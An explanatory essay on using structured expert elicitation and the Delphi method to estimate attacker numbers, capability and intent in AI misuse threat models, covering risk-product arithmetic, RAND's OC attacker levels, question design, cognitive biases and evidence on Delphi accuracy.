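# Structured expert elicitation of adversary capabilities and intent for AI misuse threat models

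## What has to be estimated about a potential attacker

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, recording and combining experts' judgements about quantities that nobody can measure directly. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of very rare accidents, and terrorism researchers have adopted it. More recently, people who study AI misuse have used it to estimate how much frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, add to the danger of cyber or biological attack. Their estimates go into a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might attack, what steps they would take, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would cause. Many of the numbers in a threat model come from experts because much of it concerns people who hide their capabilities and plans.

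### Capability, intent and opportunity

Soldiers, spies and police officers have long split a threat into three parts. Capability is the skill, money, materials and organisation an attacker can use. Intent is the attacker's aims and willingness to pursue a given kind of attack, given the alternatives. Opportunity is access to a target with a weakness the attacker can exploit. If any one of them is missing there is no attack: a chemist who wishes nobody harm poisons nobody. (An AI model has capabilities too, but a model can become more skilled without any attacker becoming so, and the two need separate estimates.)

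RAND (2024), an American research organisation, used all three parts in a study of how outsiders might steal an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. Its experts scored each method of attack from 1 to 5 for the chance that the target has the relevant weakness, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. Combining the three in one score saves time but hides disagreement, because two experts may both give a 3 when one is picturing a capable but reluctant agency and the other an eager but unskilled one.

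Attackers, unlike floods or worn valves, respond to defences. A burglar who finds a new lock on the front door may try the window. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a limit because mechanical parts do not time their failures to do the most damage. Past frequencies of attack, by contrast, reflect the defences of the time and what attackers then believed about them, so the frequency can shift when either changes. RAND's study also describes many cases in which states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and past frequencies do not cover such attacks.

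### The risk product

For misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success per attempt × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of extortion three times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 600 attempts, 12 successes and $6 million of harm a year. AI could increase the number of groups by letting people who cannot write malicious software take part, the number of attempts by speeding up preparation, the success rate by helping with the steps where attempts usually fail, and the harm per success by helping attackers pick richer victims.

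| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Annual harm if only this factor changes | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 200 | 300 | $9 million | Intent |
| Attempts per actor per year | 3 | 6 | $12 million | Both |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | $9 million | Capability |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | $7.2 million | Both |

If all four factors change at once, the annual harm is $32.4 million, 5.4 times the original figure, although the increases from changing each factor alone add up to only $13.2 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so a panel that overestimates every factor by 50% arrives at a total about five times the true figure.

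The last column is a rough guide. The probability of success depends mostly on capability and the target's defences. The number of actors depends mostly on intent, since far more people could send fraudulent emails than do. But AI can enlarge the pool of potential attackers by lowering the skill an attack requires. How often a group attacks depends on how fast it can work and how much risk of arrest it accepts. Harm depends on both capability, which limits the size of the target within reach, and intent, which determines whether the attacker aims to collect a ransom or shut down a hospital. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI may give more people an incentive to attack and may also let each of them attack faster.

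The product has no separate term for intent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and infer intent from the type of attacker and the type of attack. This inference is reasonable for a ransomware gang, which wants money, but weaker for a state agency, which may break into a power grid and then do nothing for years.

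Multiplying the factors as if they were unrelated can also mislead. Suppose the 100 newcomers in the example succeed in only 0.5% of their attempts, while the 200 veterans stay at 2%. The average falls to 1.5%, and 300 groups making three attempts each achieve 13.5 successes a year instead of 18. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independent parameters and describes the assumption as rarely justified. Replacing it takes a lot of work, because the number of pairwise correlations grows from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

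### Classes of attacker

A partial remedy is to estimate newcomers and veterans separately. An actor class is a group of potential attackers that a model treats alike, such as lone novices, criminal gangs or state agencies. For cyber attack, several research groups have adopted the five-level scale of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) from RAND's 2024 study. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints the definitions unchanged.

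| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
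| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders: fewer resources, much access) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
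| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

RAND's OC levels classify operations, and one agency can run operations at several levels. Under RAND's definitions, a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 operations only for its few highest priorities. To apply the levels to attackers, the cyber study by Murray and colleagues defines an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

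The scale measures only resources. OC3 includes extortion gangs, well-funded terrorist organisations and angry employees, which RAND groups together because robust defence against each takes a comparable investment. This grouping helps a security team decide what to buy, but it is much less useful for analysing intent, because these attackers have almost no goals in common. The scale also does not carry over to biology, where a budget for hackers is little evidence of skill in growing a virus.

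### Baseline, uplift and thin records

The baseline is the estimated level of a risk, or of one factor in it, when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the change from that baseline caused by access to an AI model. In the invented example, the baseline is $6 million a year and the uplift is $26.4 million. Without a baseline, an analyst could blame AI for losses that extortion gangs were already causing.

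Good records would settle the baseline, but there are few of the most serious attacks to count, and biological attacks are the extreme case. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the rate, but the limit is loose. If the true annual chance were 5%, thirty years in a row without an attack would still occur about one time in five.

Attackers also conceal themselves. According to RAND, most state-backed intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of detected operations are therefore too low, especially for the strongest attackers. Published reports are also selective. AI developers describe some of the misuse they catch, but participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues'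 paper worried that companies highlight their successes and leave out their failures. Software vulnerability databases typically omit whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did, and damage figures vary widely between sources.

The AI-free baseline is disappearing because, as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, new incidents no longer show what they could do without it. For their cyber study, Murray and colleagues use older statistics, often from the two or three years before publication, and treat that period as one before attackers used AI widely. Their baseline assumes that any AI then available could not solve even the easiest of the test tasks used to estimate uplift. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in May 2024 solved 12.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. That is five exercises, presumably including some of the easiest, so the older data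 are probably not quite free of AI either. Jackson and colleagues expect that analysts may eventually have to rely on uplift studies, which compare recruited participants working with and without AI. These experiments can measure skill, but not how many people would want to attack.

Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data. RAND's experts agreed far more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about those at OC4 and OC5, for which there is the least public evidence.

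### Capability tests and the demand for risk estimates

Data on how AI models score on tests of hacking, biology and other skills are plentiful. Frontier AI companies have built their safety policies around these scores, so that a model which passes a set threshold triggers prescribed safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that such thresholds apply to a model's capabilities, which are a source of risk rather than the risk itself. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so that about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that raises one step to 90% brings the total to just under 6%. If no group that could use the model has any interest in the target, the risk does not change. Tests are still cheap and repeatable, and they give results before anyone has been harmed. Murray and colleagues also use the results as evidence for experts' estimates of each factor.

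European regulation has made this question a practical one for AI developers. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Signatories with the most advanced models commit to modelling each systemic risk, including cyber offence and biological weapons, and estimating its probability and severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant rules, lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk to consider.

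The code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both modelling and estimation. Its glossary defines the phrase only in general terms, as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, and the code prescribes no particular method. A verbal rating such as "moderate" counts as an estimate. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among specialists on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The code also partly retains the older approach. Developers must consider their risk analysis when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they define the tiers for that decision by model capabilities and may add risk estimates to them.

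Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August as the date of the first formal requests to developers.

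### Putting numbers on judgement

Calculating the risk product requires a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something given what they know. An expert who only calls an attack "unlikely" hasn't provided that number. An analyst who puts 20% on a successful attack on a national power grid this year should be indifferent between the two sides of a bet on it at odds of four to one against.

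Experts usually give percentiles for quantities such as the number of actors. An expert whose 5th percentile is 50 groups and whose 95th is 900 thinks there is a 5% chance of fewer than 50 groups and a 5% chance of more than 900.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give 20% to each of 100 events and about 20 happen, they are well calibrated at that level. A single forecast is not enough to judge calibration. Good calibration also does not guarantee useful forecasts. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts do not help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

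Forecasters who can tell such days apart get better Brier scores. The score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

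Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. The rule works poorly for rare, severe attacks because large relative errors barely change the score. An expert who states 1% when the true chance is 0.1% adds only 0.000081 to the expected penalty, which is too small to detect in any realistic number of questions, yet the resulting estimate of annual harm is ten times too high.

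## Choosing the experts and writing the questions

An analyst can learn very little from scores about who is good at estimating rare attacks, so the choice of experts and the exact questions matter a great deal.

### Who can serve

Domain specialists, such as virologists or the penetration testers companies hire to attack their own networks, know where attempts usually fail. Threat intelligence analysts follow particular attackers and learn their tools and habits. Former officials have watched governments decide whether to use a weapon, though their knowledge becomes outdated after they leave office. Superforecasters are generalists with an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, but most have never worked in a laboratory or defended a network.

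No one kind of expert knows every factor that is multiplied to estimate the risk. A virologist has good grounds for estimating how often a novice would fail to grow a virus, but no special insight into how many novices want to try. A panel of virologists can therefore have expertise on capability but none on intent.

Experts also need to understand AI. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought meaningful estimates require people with both deep domain knowledge and enough understanding of AI, and that such people are very scarce. The two kinds of knowledge come from separate careers, and knowledge of AI goes out of date within months. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, which is closer to AI.

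A biosecurity survey shows how quickly forecasts of AI capability can prove wrong. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic. 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Yet most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This error makes their unconditional forecasts for 2028 harder to trust, but it does not discredit their estimates of how much such a model would add to the risk, because those questions told them to assume the model had that skill.

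Superforecasters are easier to find. Some workshop participants thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions, but Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can judge how much a given AI skill helps at one step of a cyber attack. Superforecasters predicted the results of a trial of AI help with laboratory work more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

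### Recruitment, money and secrets

Most panels consist of whoever agrees to take part. For the cyber study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues approached 43 experts and nine accepted. Taking part requires weeks or months of work, and people who already think AI-assisted attacks are a serious problem may be more willing to do it. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares language models with only six unpaid security professionals, recruited through professional networks.

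A larger panel can still have the wrong expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, and sought a mix of regions, employers and disciplines. Candidates could qualify with two years in a relevant role, for instance at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank. These criteria suit a general survey of AI risks, but someone can meet them without ever having investigated an attack.

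Shared professional concern is another source of bias. People who believe that engineered pandemics threaten humanity are more likely to make a career of preventing them, and organisers looking for experts will find them first. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise, recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams warns against treating the tournament's biorisk experts as representative of their field. The opening survey included 14 of them and the closing one seven. With seven people, the median is the fourth-highest answer, so one or two departures can move it a long way.

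Financial interests can bias a risk estimate in either direction. A developer that commissions an estimate for its own model would prefer a low one, while a security company sells more protection if the estimate is high. These interests can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the organiser decides whom to invite. Readers can at least look for such effects if the organiser publishes the number of experts who declined, the source of funds and a separate median for each professional group.

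Experts with access to secrets pose a different problem. A former intelligence officer may know of attacks that never became public and be right to give a higher figure than everyone else. But the officer cannot share that evidence, so the other panelists cannot tell whether the figure is based on it or on a hunch. If they defer to the officer, the panel adopts one person's unexamined estimate. Secret knowledge is also selective, because an agency learns most about the groups it chooses to watch.

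### From a worry to a question

"Will terrorists use AI?" is a useless question for a panel because it doesn't define "use". A group that translates a leaflet with a chatbot has used AI, so the answer is almost certainly yes, but it has no bearing on expected harm. Two experts who answer 90% and 5% may agree entirely about the world but have different events in mind.

A usable version might read as follows. Suppose that by 31 December 2027 anyone can download an AI model that solves at least 90% of a named set of hacking exercises. Suppose also that attackers have removed the model's built-in refusals and that utilities' defences stay as they are on that date. What is the probability that during 2028 at least one terrorist group of ten or fewer people, without state support, uses a cyber attack to cut off electricity or water to at least 10,000 people for at least 24 hours?

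| Element | "Will terrorists use AI?" | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Actor class | Anyone from a lone novice to a state-backed militia | Groups of up to ten people without state support |
| AI access | Any model, on any terms | A model that anyone can download |
| Safeguards | Unstated | No refusals by the model; utilities' defences frozen at the end of 2027 |
| Time window | None | Calendar year 2028 |
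| Threshold of harm | None | 10,000 people without power or water for 24 hours |
| Conditioning event | None | A downloadable model reaches 90% on the exercises by the end of 2027 |

The same experts should also answer the question for the baseline, so the analyst can calculate the uplift. The outcome in the rewritten question does not specify whether the group used AI, because incident records often leave that out.

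Asking experts to assume that defences stay fixed makes the question clearer but the scenario less realistic, because if a strong model is free to download, utilities can use it too. Without that assumption, the estimates will be closer to what might really happen, but each will include the expert's unstated guess about how fast utilities react.

Small changes to these elements can greatly change experts' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate of epidemic risk fell by about two-thirds when they also assumed that AI companies had measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and that the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Without a stated assumption about safeguards, each expert would have had to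 guess future law and company policy as well as the behaviour of attackers. The harm threshold can also change which group gives the higher forecast. In the XPT, biorisk experts expected more bioweapon attacks with over 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with over 100,000.

The conditioning event has to be something a third party could check. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) replaces a phrase like "meaningful help to novices", which a third party could not check, with the result of a randomised trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. It also narrows "bioterrorism" to epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause with engineered viruses, and leaves anthrax and state programmes to other models. It groups potential attackers into three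 classes by training, from about 150,000 people with laboratory-biology doctorates to about 200 million people without a science degree.

Murray and colleagues tie their questions to test tasks. A typical question gives the hardest coding task a model can solve and asks how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The researchers define the hardest task as one the model solves more than 90% of the time, while mostly failing at anything harder. Without this definition, one expert might imagine a model that solved the task once by luck, while another imagines one that solves it reliably. The definition is a simplification, because real models sometimes fail an easy task after solving a difficult one.

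If a forecast will eventually be scored, its question also needs a rule for deciding what happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* sets a deadline of 1 January 2030 and accepts either a declaration by one of its listed sources or a credible admission by those responsible. The XPT handled events of uncertain origin by counting them as fractions. If a later panel thought there was a 30% chance that an outbreak had started with an escape from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an escape.

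### Briefing packs and hazardous information

Organisers usually send experts a briefing pack so that they don't disagree merely because they started from different facts. Murray and colleagues supply historical frequencies, incident reports and similar past cases, along with advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that a dated account of what current AI models can do is just as necessary.

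Any mistake in a common pack will push the whole panel the same way, and the resulting agreement can look like independent confirmation. Organisers can reduce this danger by collecting a rough estimate from each expert before distributing the pack, which also lets them see how much the pack changed people's minds.

In biology, the reasons behind an estimate can themselves be dangerous, because a virologist who explains why a supposedly hard step is easy helps anyone who reads the explanation. The XPT's organisers therefore kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament, where participants wrote down and debated their reasons. They asked those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. This protects the details but removes the main check on an estimate, since nobody can tell whether a figure of 3% comes from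 laboratory experience or a misread question. A small vetted group could examine the reasons in private, or organisers could ask only about the outcome of a whole stage of work and not about the techniques within it.

### The dispute over decomposition

A panel can estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted ransomware directly, or it can estimate each step of an attack and use a model to multiply the estimates. Barrett and colleagues use the second method in their cyber models, dividing attacks into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as gaining initial access and stealing data. For one ransomware scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI skill, each expert had to provide 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, then revise them after discussion.

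The reason for this work is that people answer narrow questions better. A penetration tester has often seen whether an intruder with one employee's password can reach the rest of a company's network, but has never observed the world's total ransomware losses. Narrow questions also make it easier for the whole panel to picture the same event. When the experts still disagree, defenders can see from the model which steps they disagree about, and learn which step is worth blocking.

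Experiments in business forecasting offer some support. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a program Edmundson built in 1990 that made users identify the trend and seasonal pattern in a series of figures before forecasting it. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured ones. But those users could see the past figures, and nobody has a comparable series for the steps of a rare attack.

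Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor. The paper warns of a "false sense of accuracy", in which results change greatly with poorly supported assumptions. Malcolm Murray is an author of both this paper and the methodology it questions, so the two sides of the disagreement overlap. In the methodology, Murray and his co-authors acknowledge that a list of steps will leave out some routes an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgement. They also note that experts may each imagine a different mechanism for a narrow step, so that their combined answers describe no coherent attack.

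I find the objection from missing feedback harder to answer.

If AI makes an attack more profitable, more gangs will try it, victims will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. An expert who estimates total losses can consider all of these reactions together, but a chain of separately estimated factors leaves them out unless the modeller has added the links. Experts who accept every step but still reject the total are rejecting the model, and they can't express that disagreement if the panel answers only questions about individual steps.

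The XPT's biological questions show that two groups can disagree widely about an overall risk while giving similar forecasts for individual pathways. The biorisk experts' median probability of human extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 1%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Yet the experts expected 3.4 bioweapon attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050 and the superforecasters expected two. For laboratory escapes on that scale, the figures were 0.5 and 0.68. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the pathways, or that the experts had other pathways in mind. The questions also differ in date and scale, so the answers do not strictly contradict each other.

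Asking for both the parts and the total exposes such gaps while the experts are still available to explain them. Righetti did this on a small scale, asking six experts and five superforecasters for their own values for his six-parameter model and for overall judgements. How finely to split a question depends partly on the evidence. Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step when data describe its outcome but not how attackers achieved it, and Barrett and colleagues keep the steps broad for state agencies, whose methods are often unknown. Adversarial risk analysis goes further and splits up the attacker's own decision.

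### How errors combine

An attacker's success at one step can depend on their success at another. Suppose an attack has two steps and half of all attackers succeed at each. A quarter succeed at both if the steps are independent, but half do if the same skilled attackers succeed each time. Analysts can account for this by asking for the chance of success at the second step among attackers who have passed the first, as Barrett and colleagues do.

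An expert's errors on different questions can also be correlated, and conditional wording does not fix that. Someone who overestimates how much AI helps with writing malware will probably also overestimate how much it helps with evading detection.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for the four factors of the risk product. Say that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way. Because the factors multiply, their errors add on a logarithmic scale. Independent errors partly cancel, and their combined spread grows with the square root of the number of factors:

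independent errors: 3^√4 = 3² = 9

errors that move together: 3⁴ = 81

The invented extortion example has a baseline of $6 million a year. If the errors are independent, the range is about $670,000 to $54 million, but if they move together, it widens to about $74,000 to $486 million.

Suppose the same experts could estimate the total directly to within a factor of 20. Splitting the question would improve the estimate if their errors were independent but make it much worse if the errors moved together. With errors that moved together, each narrow answer would have to be right to within a factor of about 2.1 to match the direct estimate.

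In each simulation run, Barrett and colleagues draw the values for all the factors from one expert, which preserves that person's tendency to estimate high or low across factors. This method cannot reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares.

### Anchors, categories and stories

Even a precise question can bias the answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A baseline in a briefing pack, with sources attached, should influence experts more than an obviously irrelevant number does.

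Murray and colleagues ran a small check on whether a cybersecurity expert would accept the figures he was given. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he disputed all three. This suggests that one reviewer was paying attention, but an expert who spots a false figure could still be influenced by it. A person who rejects 70% as too high may settle on 50% when they would otherwise have said 30%. By contrast, one expert in the cyber study apparently ignored the baseline for no AI help, and gave an estimate with AI help that was only a third of it.

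Analysts cannot just withhold the baseline, because experts would then measure uplift from different starting points. Analysts could instead give it to half the panel at the start and to the other half only after a first estimate, then compare the two groups' estimates.

The categories listed in a question also affect the answers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". For another group, the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it reached only 14% because people largely overlooked the missing causes. A threat model that names five routes of attack and ends with "any other route" could lead experts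 to underestimate the unnamed routes in the same way.

Numerical ranges have a similar effect, because people tend to spread probability across the ranges a form offers. If a form has one range for losses above $100 million, splitting it into three will usually raise the total probability experts assign to such losses. Analysts can avoid ranges by asking for percentiles. If they need ranges, they can divide them differently for each half of the panel.

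Vivid detail can make an event seem more likely, even though adding conditions never raises its probability. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. A briefing pack that describes a lonely graduate student, a chatbot and a garage laboratory could inflate estimates in the same way. The analyst can first ask for the probability of any attack of the given size, by any route, and use the answer as an upper limit on the estimate for the specific scenario.

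## The Delphi method

The Delphi method pools expert judgement through repeated anonymous questionnaires instead of a meeting. Each expert answers alone, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and the experts may then revise their answers. The median or mean of the last round becomes the group's estimate.

### From Soviet bombs to Soviet intentions

RAND developed the method in the early 1950s for the US Air Force. RAND staff had earlier tried to combine racing tipsters' forecasts, which they could check against the next day's results. The first Delphi study concerned an adversary's plans and allowed no such check. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The panel was made up of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability,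 a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after several more questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

The work stayed secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer described it publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2, but nobody could tell whether the final range was any nearer the truth. The question also covered only what an attack would require, not whether the Soviet Union would want to launch one.

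The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) examined intent. CIA employees rated, from 0 to 100, how much priority the Soviet Union would give to upgrading various strategic capabilities over the following 5 to 15 years. They put ballistic missile defence at or near the top. Their written comments showed that many ratings depended on how arms control talks would end, so the organisers repeated some of the questions under three stated scenarios. In the scenario where the talks collapsed, nearly half the panel ranked intelligence, warning and control third among four broad missions. In the scenario with a comprehensive agreement, 78% ranked it first. Some of the apparent disagreement about Soviet intentions had therefore come from different expectations about the talks.

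These ratings are hard to use in a threat model because they are not probabilities, and no later event could show that a priority of 75 out of 100 should have been 60.

### How a Delphi runs

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives three defining features of the method: anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary as the group's answer. An analyst might use the method to estimate how many criminal groups can carry out a certain kind of extortion.

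Each expert first writes down an estimate, a range and the reasons for both, without seeing the others' answers. The analyst should keep these first answers, because they are the only ones the group has not influenced.

The organiser then sends back the median, the interquartile range (the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers) and the reasons. In the CIA exercise, the comments filled between two and nine pages, mostly word for word, with a code number in place of each name. The organiser has considerable power at this point. OTexts' *The Delphi method* notes that the experts never meet, so the organiser is responsible for passing on any important information. For example, a virologist's objection loses most of its force if the organiser cuts it to one line and prints it below twenty comments that support the median.

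In the next round, the experts keep or revise their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts whose estimates fall outside the interquartile range are invited to defend or reconsider them. This draws out unusual evidence, but it also puts the burden of proof on the minority. An expert whose guess happens to fall near the median never has to explain it. Asking everyone for reasons avoids this problem but makes more work for the panel.

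Organisers can fix the number of rounds in advance or stop when answers no longer change much. Waiting for agreement is a poor rule because experts usually come to agree whether or not they have learned anything. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that the initial spread of answers kept shrinking from round to round in most of RAND's exercises. The CIA's organisers concluded that two rounds were enough unless a significant new fact turned up.

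In the last step, most organisers aggregate the final answers by taking the median, which a single extreme estimate cannot move far. But expected harm can depend heavily on high estimates, which have little effect on the median. A modeller can instead keep each expert's final answers separate, as Barrett and colleagues do in their simulations, so the result shows the remaining disagreement.

### Variants

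| Variant | Procedure | Use in a threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Anonymous written rounds, often after an open round in which the experts propose the items | Can reveal attack routes the organiser had missed, but takes months |
| Modified | Starts from a prepared questionnaire, or changes another element, for example by adding a meeting | Gives comparable numbers from the start, within the organiser's categories |
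| Policy | Looks for the strongest opposing positions on a decision instead of agreement | Gives arguments for and against a safeguard, but usually no probability |
| Real-time | Has no separate rounds; a computer updates the summary whenever someone answers | Takes days, but early answers can steer later ones |

The term "modified Delphi" is used loosely, so readers have to check what the organiser changed. The American systems researcher Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi around 1970. Helmer had already suggested automatic processing for panelists who live far apart. McKiernan (2007) described a digital conference version as one of two forms in active use. In real-time Delphi, a panelist who logs in only once will miss any objection that arrives later.

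The IDEA protocol is a related procedure in which experts make private estimates before and after a group discussion. Some researchers have also run Delphi rounds with language models instead of experts.

### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose five experts estimate the number of capable extortion groups. The true number is 400, but nobody knows it. Experts A, B and C count the groups that appear in police reports. D and E add groups that the police have never detected.

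| | Round 1 | Round 2 if experts move towards the median | Round 2 if experts accept D's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40 | 100 | 250 |
| Expert B | 90 | 120 | 300 |
| Expert C | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| Expert D | 380 | 230 | 400 |
| Expert E | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| Median | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| Highest minus lowest | 860 | 200 | 350 |
| Error of the median | 250 | 250 | 50 |

When the experts drift towards the median, the range shrinks by more than three-quarters, but the median's error stays the same. The true value, which was inside the first range, is now outside the new one. The mean's error grows from 88 to 220. An analyst who uses 150 groups instead of 400 in the risk product underestimates the annual harm by more than 60%.

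If the experts accept D's point that police reports miss many groups, the error falls to 50 but the range is wider, at 350, so an organiser who judges success by agreement would prefer the less accurate result.

The CIA panel's estimates also converged, with the average interquartile range falling from about 39 points in the first round to 31 in the second. The report compares this with Dalkey's experiments, in which the spread shrank from round to round but the error did not fall when nobody had relevant facts.

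### Evidence on accuracy

Dalkey tested the method on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered about 350 almanac-style questions in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, producing about 13,000 answers. Anonymous feedback made the group estimates more accurate more often than not, whereas face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. The average error in the first round also rose steadily with the spread of the answers. An analyst who publishes only the narrow final range therefore leaves out useful evidence of the likely error, namely the first-round spread.

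How far people changed their answers depended on their distance from the group median and from the truth. This may be because people who knew something about a question tended to hold firm while those who were guessing moved. That requires somebody on the panel to know something, which is likely for almanac questions but may not be for the plans of a hidden group.

The broadest early review of experiments on Delphi is Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups outperformed a simple statistical combination of individual estimates in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

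Those counts are encouraging, but they give only the direction of the effect, not its size. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea, for instance in how much the panelists know and what feedback they receive. They think a properly run Delphi might do better. The editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that the few validation studies often leave out the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which features of the method make estimates more accurate.

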